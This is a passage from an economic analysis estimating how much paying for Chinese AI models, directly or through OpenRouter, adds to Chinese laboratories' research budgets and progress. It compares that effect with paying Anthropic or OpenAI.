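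One model's price is a reasonable estimate for the most popular models. Yicai Global names four of the six leading Chinese models, all cheap "Flash" versions, and these handled 92% of the six models' tokens. But a few expensive models could raise the total. At the prices listed in *coding plan*, on the personal website jia.je, Kimi K3 would cost about $1.28 per million tokens with the same mix, or 21 times as much. If K3 or similarly priced models handled 5% of the Chinese tokens, total spending would double to about $950 million.

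Two other sources allow a rough check. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates that OpenRouter charges a fee of about 5% and had annualised revenue of $140 million in July 2026, so its customers were spending about $2.8 billion a year on all models. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume cost per token falls* reports that open-weight models cost about a seventh as much as frontier models that month on Vercel's similar service. If Chinese models had the same discount on OpenRouter and 71% of the tokens, customers would have been spending about $740 million a year on them. This is higher than the middle estimate but well within the range.

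Tunguz, in *model release exhaustion*, put the price of the six most-used models on OpenRouter much higher, at $0.50 per million tokens in August. At that price, a year of Chinese-model traffic would cost $3.9 billion, more than Sacra's figures imply for all models together in July. Tunguz may not have allowed for the discount on cached tokens.

Most of this money probably doesn't reach the developers. V4.1 Flash had 25 hosts on OpenRouter, and the largest handled 13.2% of its tokens, so DeepSeek's share was at most 13.2%. Newer models may have fewer hosts. The estimate therefore assumes that 20% of spending reaches the developers, with a range of 5% to 60%. It also assumes a gross margin of 50%, which is between the margins on Z.ai's and DeepSeek's APIs, with a range from MiniMax's 18% to DeepSeek's 83%. The other assumptions are the same as for the subscriber.

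With the middle values, Chinese laboratories gain $52 million of research money a year, or $17 million of effective research money. The effective amount is about 1.2% of what Z.ai, MiniMax and DeepSeek together were spending on research and related costs in the first part of 2026, which was about $1.5 billion a year. It would be a smaller share of all Chinese AI research spending, since the $1.5 billion leaves out Moonshot, Alibaba and others.

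Setting every assumption to its highest value gives $2.5 billion, which is more than the three companies were spending on research. The more realistic range is $1.8 million to $160 million.

### Which assumptions matter most

Changing one assumption at a time, while keeping the others at their middle values, gives these results for effective research money:

| Assumption changed | Subscriber | All Chinese models on OpenRouter |
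|---|---|---|
| Investor multiplier, 0 to 2 | $121 to $1,107 | $10 million to $48 million |
| Progress per extra dollar, 10% to 100% | $95 to $955 | $5 million to $52 million |
| Share of the sale not replaced, 30% to 100% | $136 to $455 | $7 million to $25 million |
| Gross margin, low to high | $246 to $444 | $11 million to $24 million |
| Share reaching the laboratory, 5% to 60% | Always 100% | $4 million to $52 million |
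| Total spending, low to high | Always $2,400 | $8 million to $53 million |

For the subscriber, the chip constraint changes the estimate tenfold and the investor multiplier changes it ninefold. In the OpenRouter case, the chip constraint has twice the effect of the investor multiplier, but the share of the money that reaches the laboratories has a larger effect than either. A government or trade group could improve the estimate most by finding out which companies host Chinese models and what those companies pay the developers.

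The investor multiplier could be larger for DeepSeek. In October the company raised about $15 billion, more than 30 times its annualised revenue in July. If its valuation had risen by only 0.1% for each 1% of extra revenue, the multiplier would have been about 3. Applying that multiplier to all the Chinese models on OpenRouter raises the middle estimate from $17 million to about $68 million. But if investors in October cared as little about sales as those in the first round, the multiplier was close to zero.

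### From money to months

Turning these sums into time requires a link between a laboratory's resources and its progress. Scott Alexander's estimate, mentioned earlier, is that ten times as much computing power is worth a lead of one to two years. If research spending works the same way, a laboratory that increases its effective spending by a fraction *x* moves ahead by:

*T* × log₁₀(1 + *x*)

Here *T* is 12 to 24 months. Doubling the budget, for example, would put the laboratory 3.6 to 7.2 months ahead of where it would otherwise have been. The three cases give:

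| Customer | Increase in effective research spending | Time gained, middle assumptions | More realistic range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber | 0.00005% | 7 to 14 seconds | 1 to 80 seconds |
| Firm using Z.ai's API | 0.1% | 4 to 8 hours | 40 minutes to 2 days |
| Firm running its own copy | None | None | Depends on what it publishes |
| All Chinese models on OpenRouter | 1.2% | 2 to 4 days | 5 hours to a month |

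The first two rows are about Z.ai, and the last combines Z.ai, MiniMax and DeepSeek as if they were one laboratory. A gain for Z.ai speeds up China's best models only if Z.ai makes them or other laboratories learn from its work.

This conversion is the weakest part of the estimate. Alexander compared very large differences in computing power, and nobody has tested whether the same relationship holds for a change of 0.1%. Research money also pays for salaries and data, which may speed up progress by more or less than the same money spent on chips.

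Z.ai's recent progress doesn't fit a simple link with spending either. The company reports that its models' score on Artificial Analysis's index rose from 32 to 60 in about 11 months. Its research spending in the first half of 2026 was only 34% higher than a year earlier. By Alexander's relationship, that increase would add 1.5 to 3 months of progress. Much of the improvement must have come from the research it was already paying for, better methods, cheaper computing or other laboratories' work.

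Some research spending also produces far more progress than the average. For example, the extra training behind GLM-5.3's gains in coding took Z.ai only a month, and all of the company's research cost about $53 million a month in the first half of the year. A customer's payment would have contributed much more to Z.ai's progress than the table suggests if it had made that training possible sooner, but it might have contributed nothing if it had funded an experiment that failed.

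It is also uncertain whether the time gained adds up from year to year. In Alexander's relationship, a laboratory with a slightly larger budget stays slightly ahead, so a subscriber who pays for five years still gains it only 7 to 14 seconds. If progress is instead proportional to total research spending, the subscriber's $318 would gain the laboratory about 16 seconds each year, or 80 seconds after five years.

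### Paying a home laboratory instead

The same calculation works for a subscriber who pays $200 a month to a domestic laboratory such as Anthropic. Anthropic's research budget isn't public. Assuming it is ten times that of MiniMax and Z.ai combined, roughly in line with the difference in computing spending given earlier, it is about $12 billion a year.

Suppose Anthropic has the 63% gross margin it expected for 2026 and can buy chips at normal prices, so *c* is 1. With the other middle assumptions unchanged, the subscription gives it about $1,520 of research money a year, nearly five times the effective amount Z.ai would get. But Anthropic's budget is so much larger than Z.ai's that this speeds Anthropic up by only 2 to 3 seconds.

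The true figure may be even smaller. Anthropic's revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026). If the $30 billion is an annual rate, a 63% margin would leave about $19 billion a year, so the company could afford a research budget well above $12 billion.

Some of Anthropic's progress would also reach Chinese laboratories through imitation. If 58% of a change in the leader's position reaches the rival after a year, as in the earlier example, the subscription would speed up a Chinese laboratory by 1 to 2 seconds. A person who switches from Z.ai to Anthropic would still slow Z.ai by about 6 to 12 seconds overall. A person who subscribes to Anthropic without giving up a Chinese service would speed up both sides, but would speed up Anthropic more.

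Most people who pay for AI spend much less than $200. ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month, and OpenAI has about 50 million subscribers, according to Michigan Public's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026). If they all paid $20 a month, they would spend $12 billion a year, and OpenAI's 39% gross margin would leave $4.7 billion. If OpenAI also had a $12 billion research budget and had to cut it by $4.7 billion, Alexander's relationship implies a setback of about 2.5 to 5 months. The real setback would probably be smaller, because some subscribers have cheaper plans and OpenAI could raise more money from investors, unless the loss of so many customers also deterred them.
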